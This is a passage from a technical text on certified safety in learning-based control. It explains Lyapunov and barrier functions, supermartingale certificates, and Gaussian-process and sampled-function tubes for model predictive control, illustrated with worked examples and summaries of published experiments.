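Bıyık and colleagues' agent needs a known route back to safe states from every new state. Control engineers often avoid tracking paths by looking for a quantity that falls at every step, as a ball loses height when it rolls into a bowl. If they find one, the system can never leave the region where that quantity is at or below its starting value.

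### Lyapunov functions

Let the goal be the state 0. A Lyapunov function $v$ is a continuous function that equals zero at the goal and is positive everywhere else. Its level set $\mathcal{V}(c)$ contains all states with $v(x) \le c$. Suppose that under the policy $\pi$,

$$v\big(f(x, \pi(x))\big) < v(x) \quad \text{for every } x \ne 0 \text{ in } \mathcal{V}(c).$$

If the current state's value is at most $c$, the next state's value is lower, so the next state also lies in $\mathcal{V}(c)$. The same argument applies at every later step, so $\mathcal{V}(c)$ is invariant. If the dynamics and policy are continuous, the state also converges to the goal. To enforce a constraint $g(x) \ge h$, the engineer chooses $c$ small enough that every state in the level set satisfies it.

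For example, let $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + 0.5x_t^3$ and $v(x) = |x|$. The next value of $v$ is $|x|(0.5 + 0.5x^2)$, which is smaller than $|x|$ when $0 < |x| < 1$, so every level set $\{x : v(x) \le c\}$ with $0 < c < 1$ is invariant. From 0.9 the state moves to 0.81, 0.68 and 0.49, while from 1.1 it moves to 1.22 and 1.51.

Finding a suitable $v$ is the difficult part. For mechanical systems, the energy is a natural candidate. Berkenkamp and colleagues use the value function from reinforcement learning, which adds up all future costs under a policy. Without discounting, this function falls at each step by exactly the cost of that step. With a discount factor $\gamma$, it falls only where the cost of the step exceeds $(1-\gamma)v(x)$, so it may fail to decrease in some states. A poor candidate can make the certified region smaller, but the method remains safe because the learner still has to check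 the decrease.

The shape of $v$ also limits the certified region. If the level sets are discs around the goal and the nearest obstacle is 0.3 from the goal, the certified disc has a radius below 0.3, even if obstacles in other directions are much farther away.

### Checking the decrease with an uncertain model

Berkenkamp and colleagues write the dynamics as $f(x,u) = f_0(x,u) + d(x,u)$, where $f_0$ is a known model from physics and $d$ is its unknown error. The system is deterministic, but the learner measures the next state with noise. A statistical model such as a GP uses these measurements to produce a prediction $\mu_n$ with a uniform error bound $\beta_n\sigma_n$, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Distances are sums of the absolute differences in each coordinate.

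If $L_v$ is a Lipschitz constant of $v$, the Lyapunov value after action $u$ is at most

$$U_n(x,u) = v\big(\mu_n(x,u)\big) + L_v\beta_n\sigma_n(x,u).$$

The learner can also keep the lowest upper bound from all rounds so far. It then has to show that $U_n(x,\pi(x)) < v(x)$ throughout the level set. A computer can't check infinitely many states one by one, so the learner uses a grid in which every state lies within a distance $\tau$ of some grid point. At the grid points, it checks the stricter condition

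$$U_n(x,\pi(x)) < v(x) - L_{dv}\tau, \qquad L_{dv} = L_vL_f(L_\pi+1) + L_v,$$

where $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy.

The extra margin covers the states in between. Let $x$ be any state and $z$ its nearest grid point.

1. The two states differ by at most $\tau$, so the policy's actions differ by at most $L_\pi\tau$, and the state-action pairs by at most $(L_\pi+1)\tau$.
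2. The next states therefore differ by at most $L_f(L_\pi+1)\tau$, and their Lyapunov values by at most $L_vL_f(L_\pi+1)\tau$.
3. The Lyapunov values of $x$ and $z$ themselves differ by at most $L_v\tau$.

Adding these differences shows that the change in $v$ from $x$ is at most $L_{dv}\tau$ greater than the change from $z$. Since $v$ falls by more than $L_{dv}\tau$ at $z$, it also falls at $x$.

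The theorem lists only grid points inside the level set. This leaves a small gap, because the grid point nearest to a state inside the set may lie just outside it. To close the gap, the check has to include those outside points too.

### What the grid costs

Let $L_v = 2$, $L_f = 1.1$ and $L_\pi = 3$. Then $L_{dv} = 2 \times 1.1 \times 4 + 2 = 10.8$. If the smallest worst-case decrease, $v(x) - U_n(x,\pi(x))$, is 0.05, the grid must have $\tau < 0.05/10.8 \approx 0.0046$. Model uncertainty makes the worst-case decrease smaller than the true decrease. With $\beta_n\sigma_n = 0.01$, the upper bound can be as much as $2L_v\beta_n\sigma_n = 0.04$ above the true next value, so the true decrease may have to be 0.09 to guarantee a worst-case decrease of 0.05.

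In $d$ dimensions, a grid with spacing $s$ leaves some states $ds/2$ from the nearest grid point. Covering the cube $[-1,1]^d$ to within $\tau$ therefore takes about $(d/\tau)^d$ points. The last column assumes one million checks per second.

| State variables | Grid points, $L_\pi = 3$ | Grid points, $L_\pi = 1$ | Time for $L_\pi = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 190,000 | 66,000 | 0.2 seconds |
| 4 | $5.6 \times 10^{11}$ | $6.9 \times 10^{10}$ | 6.5 days |
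| 6 | $4.7 \times 10^{18}$ | $2.1 \times 10^{17}$ | 150,000 years |

A smoother policy reduces the number of grid points by a factor of 8 in four dimensions, but the number still grows exponentially with dimension. An adaptive grid, which Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest for larger systems, can reduce it much more. Where $v$ falls by 0.5 instead of 0.05, the spacing can be ten times as wide, so covering that part of a four-dimensional grid takes 10,000 times fewer points.

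No grid of this kind can certify the states closest to the goal. The true next value is never negative, so the check fails wherever $v(x) \le L_{dv}\tau$. In the example, with $\tau$ at its limit, this includes every state within 0.025 of the goal. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore rely on the stabilising starting policy near the goal and exempt its actions there from the stricter condition.

### Learning inside the level set

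To improve its model, the learner has to try actions that its policy would not choose. It may take action $u$ in state $x$ if $x$ lies in the certified level set $\mathcal{V}(c_n)$ and $U_n(x,u) \le c_n$. The action can raise the Lyapunov value, for instance from 0.6 to 0.9 when $c_n = 1$, because the next state still lies in the level set, where the certified policy can take over as a backup.

The idealised algorithm measures the allowed state-action pair with the widest interval for the next Lyapunov value. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, after finitely many measurements, it has explored everything that a learner with nearly exact knowledge could safely reach using the same Lyapunov function. The proof resembles the one for SafeOpt. It requires a known bound on the RKHS norm of the model error and the ability to steer to any state in the level set.

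The ideal algorithm must find the policy with the largest certified level set, which is intractable, so the practical version improves the policy by gradient descent on the predicted cost, with a penalty based on how close $U_n$ comes to breaking the decrease condition. The penalty includes $L_{dv}\tau$, so it also favours smooth policies. The learner then computes the largest level set it can certify for the new policy. If this set is smaller than the old policy's, the learner can return to the old policy.

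Berkenkamp and colleagues tested this version on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor is too weak to recover beyond a certain angle. The known model was a linear approximation with too low a mass and no friction, and the policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. After 50 data points, the certified region had grown but still lay inside the true one, control performance had improved greatly, and the pendulum had never fallen.

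The run departed from the theory in an important way. The theorem requires

$$\beta_n = B + 4\sigma\sqrt{\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)},$$

where $B$ bounds the norm of the model error, $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\gamma_n$ is the information gain. The experiment fixed $\beta_n$ at 2, because the theoretical intervals were too wide for efficient learning. This value can satisfy the formula only if $B$ is below 2 and the noise term is small. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that it gives high confidence only at each state separately, so the joint safety theorem doesn't cover the run. The practical algorithm also has no exploration guarantee.

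### Control barrier functions

A Lyapunov function proves more than safety requires, since a car can drive around safely without approaching any particular goal. A control barrier function $b$ only has to keep the system inside the set where $b(x) \ge 0$. In continuous time, every state in the set must have an available action for which

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,b(x) \ge -\kappa\, b(x)$$

for a chosen $\kappa > 0$. The value may fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If the policy always meets this condition, $b$ at time $t$ is at least $b(x_0)e^{-\kappa t}$, so it never becomes negative. In discrete time, the condition is $b(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\kappa)b(x_t)$ with $0 < \kappa \le 1$. A disturbance of size up to $w$ can lower the next value by $L_bw$, where $L_b$ is a Lipschitz constant of $b$, so the predicted next value must exceed $(1-\kappa)b(x_t)$ by at least that amount.

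The earlier car can brake at 5 metres per second squared. If $D$ is its distance from the wall and $s$ is its speed, then $b = D - s^2/10$ is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. This is a better barrier function than $D$, which can be positive even when the car can no longer stop in time. Under full braking, $D$ and the stopping distance $s^2/10$ both fall at the rate $s$, so $b$ stays constant and the condition holds.

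Now suppose the braking is uncertain by 0.5. In the worst case, the stopping distance falls at a rate of only $0.9s$, and $b$ falls at a rate of $0.1s$. At $b = 0$ no action is certain to keep the car safe, so this function is no longer valid. The proof works again with $b = D - s^2/9$, which assumes the weakest possible braking. At 10 metres per second, the car then has to keep 11.1 metres from the wall instead of 10.

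When the model error varies from state to state, a GP can supply the bound. Chekan and Langbort (2022), in *Safety-Aware Learning-Based Control of Systems with Uncertainty Dependent Constraints*, consider $\dot x = a(x) + G(x)u + d(x)$ with $a$ and $G$ known and $d$ unknown. For one state variable and a known barrier function, the tightened condition is

$$b'(x)\big(a(x) + G(x)u + \mu_n(x)\big) - |b'(x)|\,\beta_n\sigma_n(x) \ge -\kappa\, b(x).$$

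The second term subtracts the worst-case effect of the model error. They again use a grid and Lipschitz continuity to check the condition over a whole region.

Chekan and Langbort's main result covers constraints that depend on the unknown term itself, such as $b(x) = b_0(x) + m\,d(x)$ with $b_0$ and $m$ known. The rate of change of $b$ then involves the slope of $d$ and the product of $d$ with its slope, so they derive confidence intervals for these as well. The slope of the model error also matters for some known constraints. In the car, the brake changes the speed, which changes the distance, so working with distance directly requires a condition on its second derivative. In systems of this type, the slope of the error can enter that condition. Chekan and Langbort carry out the derivation for a single state variable.

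### Random disturbances

Lyapunov and barrier conditions can tolerate disturbances with a hard limit. If the disturbance is random, a single bad draw can raise $v$ even under a good policy. The usual remedy is to require only that the expected value of $v$ doesn't rise. A non-negative quantity with this property is a supermartingale, which gives a bound on the probability of ever leaving the safe region.

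Let $M(x) \ge 0$ be such a function, with $M(x_0) \le 1$ at the start and $M(x) \ge \lambda$ in every unsafe state. Stop the process as soon as $M$ reaches $\lambda$. Its expected value at that point is still at most $M(x_0)$. If the process reaches $\lambda$ with probability $q$, the expected value is at least $q\lambda$, so

$$P(\text{the system ever becomes unsafe}) \le \frac{M(x_0)}{\lambda} \le \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

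With $\lambda = 10$, the system stays safe forever with a probability of at least 90%. A stochastic barrier function can also let the expected value rise by up to $\alpha$ per step, but the bound after $N$ steps is then $(M(x_0) + \alpha N)/\lambda$. This bound weakens with every step, as it did for the pendulum certificates of Reed and colleagues.

Safety for all time is impossible if every step carries at least a fixed risk of leaving the region, as it usually does with normally distributed disturbances. The system may still have a good chance of reaching a target before anything goes wrong, and Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, certify this probability. For a required probability $p < 1$, their reach-avoid supermartingale has to satisfy

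- $M(x) \ge 0$ everywhere;
- $M(x) \le 1$ at every possible starting state;
- $M(x) \ge 1/(1-p)$ at every unsafe state;
- an expected decrease of at least some $\varepsilon > 0$ per step, at every state outside the target where $M(x) \le 1/(1-p)$.

The fixed decrease $\varepsilon$ bounds the expected time until the system reaches the target or $M$ reaches $1/(1-p)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 100 steps. The guarantee ends when the system reaches the target, so a robot that keeps running after that needs another safety argument.

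In their algorithm, one neural network represents the policy and another represents $M$. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces the initial policy. A verifier then checks the expected decrease on a grid, using the earlier margin $L_{dv}\tau$ with $M$ in place of $v$. To bound the expected value at the next state, it divides the possible disturbances into cells and weights the highest value in each cell by the cell's probability. States that fail the check become training data for both networks, and the process repeats with a finer grid.

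Žikelić and colleagues tested three simulated tasks, each with two state variables and a three-hour time limit. The baseline in the table first learns a certificate for reaching the target, then derives its implications for safety. In the repair test, the policy started with 20 rounds of ordinary training instead of 100.

| Task | Certified probability | Baseline | Repair of a weak policy |
|---|---|---|---|
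| Linear system | 93.3% | 83.4% | 96.7% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% | failed |
| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | failed | 80.9% |

The repair worked only when the algorithm could change the policy as well as the certificate. With the weak policy fixed, it failed on all three tasks. On the linear system, the repaired policy ended with a higher percentage than the policy that had started with more training. These percentages are lower bounds on the real success rates, and they depend on how well the search went.

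These guarantees assume known dynamics and a known disturbance distribution. They apply only to the finished policy, so the algorithm has to train in simulation. A learner on a real robot with an uncertain model would also have to subtract a bound on the model error, as Berkenkamp and colleagues do.

*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning can produce these certificates as a by-product. Let the reward be 1 in a target set and 0 elsewhere, and let $J(x)$ be the policy's expected discounted reward from state $x$, with discount factor $\gamma$. If the policy is certain to reach the target, $1/(1-\gamma) - J(x)$ falls in expectation until the policy gets there. The result extends to other long-run tasks, such as visiting a place again and again. It assumes a known invariant set, which the policy never leaves, so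 it doesn't solve the problem of finding one.

The decrease can also be tiny. If the policy needs at most $H$ steps on average to reach the target, the proof guarantees a decrease of $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{H-1}$ per step. For $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 0.0037 when $H = 100$ and about $4 \times 10^{-7}$ when $H = 1000$, while the function's values can be as large as 100. An approximate value function could easily have larger errors. Abate and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by using finite grid worlds, where they could compute the values by solving a system of equations.

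### Neural certificates in higher dimensions

Recent verifiers handle higher dimensions by dividing the state space more selectively than a uniform grid does. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) certifies reach-avoid probabilities for systems with continuous random disturbances. The method divides the state space into cells and computes the network's largest possible violation of each condition in each cell. The training loss is the sum of these violations, so if it reaches zero, the certificate is valid everywhere. The algorithm splits the cells with the largest possible violations and merges others to limit the total number. It worked for up to five state variables, whereas earlier work on the same type of system had only two-dimensional examples.

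For larger systems, Kong and colleagues train on random sample states instead. This scales to at least ten dimensions, but it guarantees only that, with high confidence, the conditions hold outside a region that is small under the sampling distribution. In ten dimensions, a cube with one millionth of the total volume has sides a quarter as long as those of the whole space, so the system might pass through even a region that small often. If the conditions fail there, the bound on the reach-avoid probability no longer follows.

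In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) reached ten dimensions without leaving out such a region. Their tool learns a Lyapunov function for a known, disturbance-free system, which may include a neural network controller. The function is a network of ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, so it divides the state space into polyhedra and is linear plus a constant on each one. Its lowest value on a polyhedron is at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to prove that the function is positive. The slope $a$ is constant on each polyhedron, so the tool only has to prove that $a \cdot f(x) < 0$ there, where $f$ now gives the rate of change of the state. It computes an upper bound on $a \cdot f(x)$ and splits the polyhedron if the bound is too loose.

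For a model of an epidemic spreading among ten connected groups, training and verification together took 77 seconds. A robot arm with two joints took 3,194 seconds, although it has only four state variables. The finished functions had 107 and 3,010 polyhedra respectively, so the running time depends strongly on the system as well as its dimension. On the epidemic model, one rival tool exceeded the one-hour limit with eight or more groups, and another with four or more. Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that verifying such functions is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

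The tool skips a cube around the goal that extends $10^{-6}$ in each direction, while competing tools exclude roughly $10^{-4}$ to 0.1. Skipping this cube matters little for safety, because a state leaving it must cross its surface, where the Lyapunov value is still very low.

More importantly, the system may leave the box on which the tool checks the decrease. One of the test systems is $\dot x_1 = -x_1 + x_1x_2$, $\dot x_2 = -x_2$ on the box from −10 to 10 in both variables. At the point (10, 5), $x_1$ increases at a rate of 40, so the state leaves the box immediately. Only a level set that fits inside the box is certain to be invariant, and it can be much smaller than the box. Yarbrough and colleagues compare the size of their boxes favourably with the regions certified by two rival tools, but those tools certify regions of attraction, which is the stronger property for safety.

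The table gives the largest systems in these experiments.

| Work | Dynamics | State variables | What the method proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | Partly unknown, no disturbance | 2 | Invariance and return to the goal, if the error bound is uniform |
| Žikelić and colleagues | Known, random | 2 | A minimum reach-avoid probability |
| Kong and colleagues, cells | Known, random | 5 | A minimum reach-avoid probability |
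| Kong and colleagues, samples | Known, random | at least 10 | The conditions hold outside a small region, with high confidence |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Known, no disturbance | 10 | A decrease throughout a box, except very close to the goal |

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) adds disturbances whose size limit may depend on the state. Its verifier runs on graphics processors and uses bounds on the network's second and third derivatives, which are tighter over large cells than a slope limit alone. The method worked on six simulated systems, but the paper calls very high-dimensional systems an open challenge because the computation required grows rapidly with the number of state variables.

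An uncertain model makes verification harder still. On each of Yarbrough's polyhedra, the condition would become $a \cdot \mu_n(x) + L_v\beta_n\sigma_n(x) < 0$, with $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$ now describing the rate of change. The verifier would have to bound the GP's prediction and uncertainty over the whole polyhedron, and both depend on every data point. The condition would also fail near the goal unless the uncertainty shrank to zero there, so the tiny excluded cube would have to grow to account for the remaining uncertainty.

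## Propagating model error through predicted trajectories

A certificate for a whole region has to hold at every state in it, including states the system will never visit. A controller can do less work by checking only the path the system is about to take. In model predictive control (MPC), the controller uses a model to plan the next $T$ steps, applies the first action, measures the new state and plans again. Because the model is imperfect, the controller surrounds the predicted path with a tube, a sequence of sets that contains every path the true system could take. If the whole tube satisfies the constraint, the true path does too.

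### How the tube grows

Let $z_k$ be the predicted state after $k$ steps and $x_k$ the true one. Suppose the true next state is $\hat f(x_k,u_k) + v_k$ with $\|v_k\| \le w$, so that $w$ covers both outside disturbances and the error of the model $\hat f$. If $\hat f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ in the state, then

$$\|x_{k+1} - z_{k+1}\| \le \|\hat f(x_k,u_k) - \hat f(z_k,u_k)\| + \|v_k\| \le L\,\|x_k - z_k\| + w.$$

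Both paths start at the measured state, so the error is at most $w$ after one step and $Lw + w$ after two. After $k$ steps, the radius of the tube is

$$r_k = w\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{k-1}) = w\,\frac{L^k - 1}{L - 1},$$

or $kw$ if $L = 1$. A plan is safe if $g(z_k) \ge h + L_g r_k$ at every step, where $L_g$ is a Lipschitz constant of the safety function.

| $L$ | Radius after 5 steps, $w = 0.01$ | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | Longest plan with radius up to 0.5, $w = 0.01$ | Same, $w = 0.001$ |
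|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.041 | 0.065 | 0.088 | no limit | no limit |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 50 steps | 500 steps |
| 1.2 | 0.074 | 0.26 | 1.87 | 13 steps | 25 steps |
| 1.5 | 0.13 | 1.13 | 66.5 | 8 steps | 13 steps |

The radius is proportional to $w$ but grows with the $k$-th power of $L$. For $L = 1.5$, reducing the disturbance bound $w$ by a factor of ten lengthens the plan from 8 steps to 13. Lowering $L$ to 1.2 with $w$ unchanged has the same effect. When $L < 1$, the radius never exceeds $w/(1-L)$.

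### Feedback lowers the effective Lipschitz constant

The formula assumes that the controller carries out a fixed list of actions, but a real controller can correct deviations as they appear. In the system $x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t + v_t$ with $w = 0.01$, each deviation grows by a factor of 1.2 per step under fixed actions. If the controller instead applies the planned action minus half the current deviation, the factor falls to $1.2 - 0.5 = 0.7$, and the radius stays below $0.01/0.3 \approx 0.033$ for a plan of any length.

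Reducing $w$ tenfold without feedback gives a narrower tube than feedback does for the first 11 steps, but by step 20 its radius is 0.19 and still growing. However, feedback uses some of the available control. The corrections here can reach 0.017, so if the motor's limit is 1, planned actions can only go up to 0.983.

With several state variables, the ordinary distance can give $L > 1$ even when feedback makes every deviation eventually die out, because a deviation can grow for a few steps first. Engineers therefore often use a weighted norm, which counts some directions more than others, and choose the weights and the feedback together to make $L$ small.

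### Ellipsoids from a Gaussian process

In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018), Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues built such tubes from a GP. Their algorithm, SafeMPC, uses the same system description as Berkenkamp and colleagues, with a known model $f_0$, an unknown error $d$ and no random disturbance. A uniform GP bound limits the error of each predicted coordinate to $\beta_n\sigma_n$.

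That bound applies to one known state and action, but after the first step, the state is known only to lie within a set. Koller and colleagues use ellipsoids for these sets because a linear map turns an ellipsoid into another ellipsoid, and checking whether an ellipsoid satisfies a linear constraint takes only one formula. Each step of the prediction works as follows.

1. The planner predicts where the centre of the ellipsoid goes, using $f_0$ and the GP mean.
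2. It replaces $f_0$ by a linear approximation around the centre and maps the ellipsoid through it, including the effect of feedback.
3. It bounds everything that this leaves out. If $\rho$ is the largest distance from the centre to any state-action pair in the ellipsoid, the bound for each coordinate is
$$\beta_n\sigma_n + L_d\,\rho + \tfrac12 L_{\nabla}\,\rho^2,$$
where $L_d$ is a Lipschitz constant of the unknown error and $L_\nabla$ limits how fast the slope of $f_0$ changes.
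4. These bounds form a box. The planner encloses the box in an ellipsoid, adds it to the ellipsoid from step 2, and encloses the sum in a new ellipsoid.

Enclosing sets in this way adds conservatism at every step. In $n$ dimensions, the smallest ball around a cube is $\sqrt n$ times as wide as the cube, which is about 1.4 times for two state variables and 3.5 times for 12.

The squared term can also make the tube grow without limit, even with good feedback. With one state variable, suppose the radius follows $r_{k+1} = 0.8r_k + \beta_n\sigma_n + 0.25r_k^2$. If $\beta_n\sigma_n = 0.01$ at every step, the radius levels off at 0.054. If $\beta_n\sigma_n$ stays above 0.04, the radius grows without limit. A learner with little data may therefore be unable to certify long plans, whatever its constraints are.

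### The terminal set and the fallback plan

A safe tube of $T$ steps does not guarantee safety at step $T+1$, so SafeMPC requires the last ellipsoid to lie inside a terminal set that is invariant under a known backup policy. The engineer has to supply the set and the policy, for example from a Lyapunov certificate, and Koller and colleagues concede that they are difficult to find for general systems.

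The controller stores each plan it certifies. If the solver finds no new plan at the next time step, the controller takes the next action from the stored plan. When the stored actions run out, it switches to the backup policy.

The safety proof is by induction, starting from a state in the terminal set, where the backup policy is available. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all GP intervals in all rounds are correct, so every tube contains the true path. A stored plan then leads back to the terminal set within $T$ steps, and the backup policy can keep the system there. New data cannot invalidate the plan, since the intervals used to compute it remain correct. The system therefore satisfies its constraints at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$.

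Proofs for MPC usually establish recursive feasibility, which means that if the current planning problem has a solution, so does the next one. The candidate solution is the old plan with its first action removed and a terminal action added at the end. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses this argument for systems with random disturbances, where a tight tube makes the underlying assumption easier to meet. Koller and colleagues could not prove recursive feasibility without further assumptions. Their solver computes new ellipsoids from the new state, and these may extend beyond the old ones, so the solver can reject the old plan even though it is safe. Storing the old plan avoids this problem.

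Planners that test random action sequences generally lack recursive feasibility too, as *Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral* (2026) points out. They may not sample any safe sequence, and some apply a weighted average that may be unsafe even if every sampled sequence is safe. For example, averaging a path to the left of a tree with a path to the right leads into the tree.

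Koller and colleagues tested SafeMPC on the same kind of simulated pendulum as Berkenkamp and colleagues, starting from 25 measurements. They compared how much the learner found out about the dynamics with planning horizons of one to five steps. With a horizon of one, it could go only one step outside the terminal set, and its progress soon levelled off. A horizon of four worked best, because at five the final ellipsoid was often too large to fit into the terminal set. Exploration improved further when the controller also planned a second path for performance, which had no safety checks but had to share its first action with the safe plan. Like Berkenkamp and colleagues, they fixed $\beta_n$ at 2, so the safety theorem doesn't cover these runs.

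GP predictions also become slow with large data sets, and the planner needs many of them for each plan. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (Jagdt, Menn and colleagues, 2026) replaces the kernel with a fixed number of sine and cosine functions. Its uniform error bound has extra terms for the part of the unknown function that the sines and cosines cannot represent. In a learning-based MPC scheme, this model explored about as well as a full GP and needed less computation when there was a lot of data.

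### The unknown function is the same at every step

SafeMPC allows the model error to take its worst value at each step separately. The predicted sets are valid, but they include paths that no single function could produce. For example, if $x_{t+1} = -x_t + c$, where $c$ is an unknown constant between −0.1 and 0.1, and $x_0 = 0$, then the true path alternates between $c$ and 0 and stays within 0.1 of 0. A planner that passes sets from step to step lets $c$ change each time, so its predicted set has a radius of 1 after ten steps.

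*Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this conservatism by sampling whole functions from the GP. The planner simulates the same actions under every sampled function, and each function stays fixed along its own path. *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC* (Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues, 2024) had already made this kind of sampling fast enough for MPC, but did not prove how many samples are enough or that the next MPC problem stays solvable.

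The 2025 proof shows that at least one sample is close to the true function. Let $e^{-\phi(\varepsilon)}$ be the probability that a random function from the zero-mean GP stays within $\pm\varepsilon$ everywhere, and let $C$ be a bound, computed from $B$ and the data, on half the squared norm of the model's error. A single sample then lies within $\varepsilon$ of the true function at all inputs with probability at least $e^{-(C + \phi(\varepsilon))}$. With

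$$N \ge \frac{\ln(\delta/2)}{\ln\!\big(1 - e^{-(C + \phi(\varepsilon))}\big)}$$

samples, at least one is this close with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $\delta = 0.01$, a 10% chance per sample requires 51 samples, and a 0.1% chance requires about 5,300. The true function need not be a random draw from the GP. It has to satisfy the usual RKHS norm bound, and although the samples themselves almost surely lie outside the RKHS, they can still come close to functions inside it.

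The planner surrounds each sampled path with a tube whose radius comes from the growth formula, with $\varepsilon + w$ as the error per step. The union of these tubes contains the true path with probability at least $1-\delta$. More samples reduce $\varepsilon$ but not $w$. The number of samples needed grows faster than any fixed power of $1/\varepsilon$ for the squared exponential kernel, and exponentially in a power of $1/\varepsilon$ for rougher kernels.

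To keep the next problem solvable, the controller discards some samples along the way. After each step, it predicts every sample's path again from the newly measured state. The prediction from a function within $\varepsilon$ of the truth can shift by at most an amount determined by $L$, $\varepsilon$ and $w$, so the controller drops any sample that shifts more. The sample within $\varepsilon$ of the truth is never dropped, and the old plan remains feasible for all remaining samples. This requires a terminal set in which one action works for all samples, and a wider safety margin. With $L = 1$ and no disturbance, the margin at step 10 is $100\varepsilon$, although the tube's radius is only $10\varepsilon$. If every sampled function also has Lipschitz constant 1, the margin is $10\varepsilon$.

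Prajapat and colleagues compared their sampled tube with Koller's on a simulated car that swerves to avoid an obstacle. The GP had 45 noise-free data points. Koller's ellipsoids were extremely large by step 14 and soon became too large to compute. The sampled tube, with up to 20 million functions, covered all 51 steps and stayed within the track. The conditions suited sampling because the disturbance bound was only $10^{-6}$ and a weighted norm gave $L = 1.0016$. Over 51 steps, this value of $L$ multiplies the one-step error by about 53, so a disturbance of 0.01 in the state would have added 0.53 to the radius however many functions they sampled.

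In a second test, feedback reduced $L$ to 0.96 for a pendulum, and 70 samples were enough to control it with a stated safety probability of 99.9%. One round of optimization took about 105 milliseconds, seven times the pendulum's 15-millisecond time step, so this version could not yet run in real time. Both tests estimated $\phi(\varepsilon)$ by counting how many samples stayed close to the mean, and their probabilities are only as reliable as that estimate.

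In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) use sampled functions to train a policy instead of solving a planning problem at every step. The policy has to meet a tightened cost limit under every sampled function. Their guarantee applies to every training episode but limits only its expected cost, so it permits occasional crashes. With $B = 3$, four state variables and $\delta = 0.05$, the proof requires at least 197 million sampled functions. They observed that far fewer were enough in practice, but the proof does not cover the smaller number.

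### Returning to the plan in one step

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, bound the error of a neural network model without a GP. They assume deterministic dynamics. Let $L_e$ be a Lipschitz constant of the difference between the true dynamics and the network, $e_T$ the largest error on the training data, and $b_T$ the largest distance from any point in a trusted domain to its nearest training point. Everywhere in that domain, the error is at most

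$$\varepsilon = L_e b_T + e_T.$$

In the one-dimensional illustration, $L_e = 0.19$, $b_T = 0.36$ and $e_T = 0.12$ give $\varepsilon = 0.19$. If a network has learned the dynamics well, the difference between its predictions and the true dynamics has a small $L_e$, so the bound can be much tighter than one based on the slope of the dynamics.

The trusted domain is a union of balls around training points, and the planner keeps the path at least $\varepsilon$ inside it. The planner also requires that, from any state within $\varepsilon$ of the plan, some allowed action would lead exactly to the next planned state if the network were correct. The true system then lands within $\varepsilon$ of that state, and the same argument applies at the next step. This is the case $L = 0$ in the growth formula, so the tube keeps a radius of $\varepsilon$ however long the plan is. Returning to the plan this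 way generally requires at least as many controls as state variables, which is true of a robot arm with directly controlled joint speeds but not of a car.

The check's margin of $\varepsilon$ allows for a change in the state but not for the correction to the planned action, so the actual state-action pair could fall outside the domain where the error bound holds. The planner already computes a limit on this correction, and adding it to the margin would fix this problem.

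| Simulated test | Training points | Guaranteed error $\varepsilon$ | Worst error observed | Worst error without the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional system | 9,000 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.2 |
| Quadrotor, 6 state variables | 9 million | 0.134 | 0.011 | 153 |
| Robot arm, 7 joints | 2,475 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.27 |
| Robot arm with obstacles | 15,266 | 0.111 | 0.107 | not reported |

The last column comes from a standard planner that used a learned model but ignored the trusted domain. It often planned through regions where the model was badly wrong, and feedback made the resulting errors worse on the quadrotor. With the checks, the quadrotor avoided all obstacles on 500 different plans. The test quadrotor has six controls, while a real one has four motors and usually 12 state variables. Knuth and colleagues estimate three Lipschitz constants from samples, each with a stated 97.5%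 chance of being high enough, which gives the whole guarantee about a 93% chance of holding.

In a follow-up, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, dropped the condition on the number of controls. Their feedback brings the true path back to the plan gradually, at a rate $\lambda$. Deviating from the plan can also take the system farther from the training data, where the model is worse. If the controller changes its action by at most $\kappa$ per unit of deviation, then in the simplest case, with ordinary distance, the radius $r$ of the tube satisfies

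$$\dot r \le -\big(\lambda - L_e(1 + \kappa)\big)\,r + \varepsilon_{\text{plan}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}$ bounds the model error on the planned path. With $\lambda = 1$, $L_e = 0.2$, $\kappa = 1$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{plan}} = 0.05$, the radius stays below 0.083. If $L_e$ were 0.5 or more, the error could grow as fast as the feedback removes it, and the tube would have no limit. Chou and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems with up to 22 state variables.

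### Tubes from network ensembles

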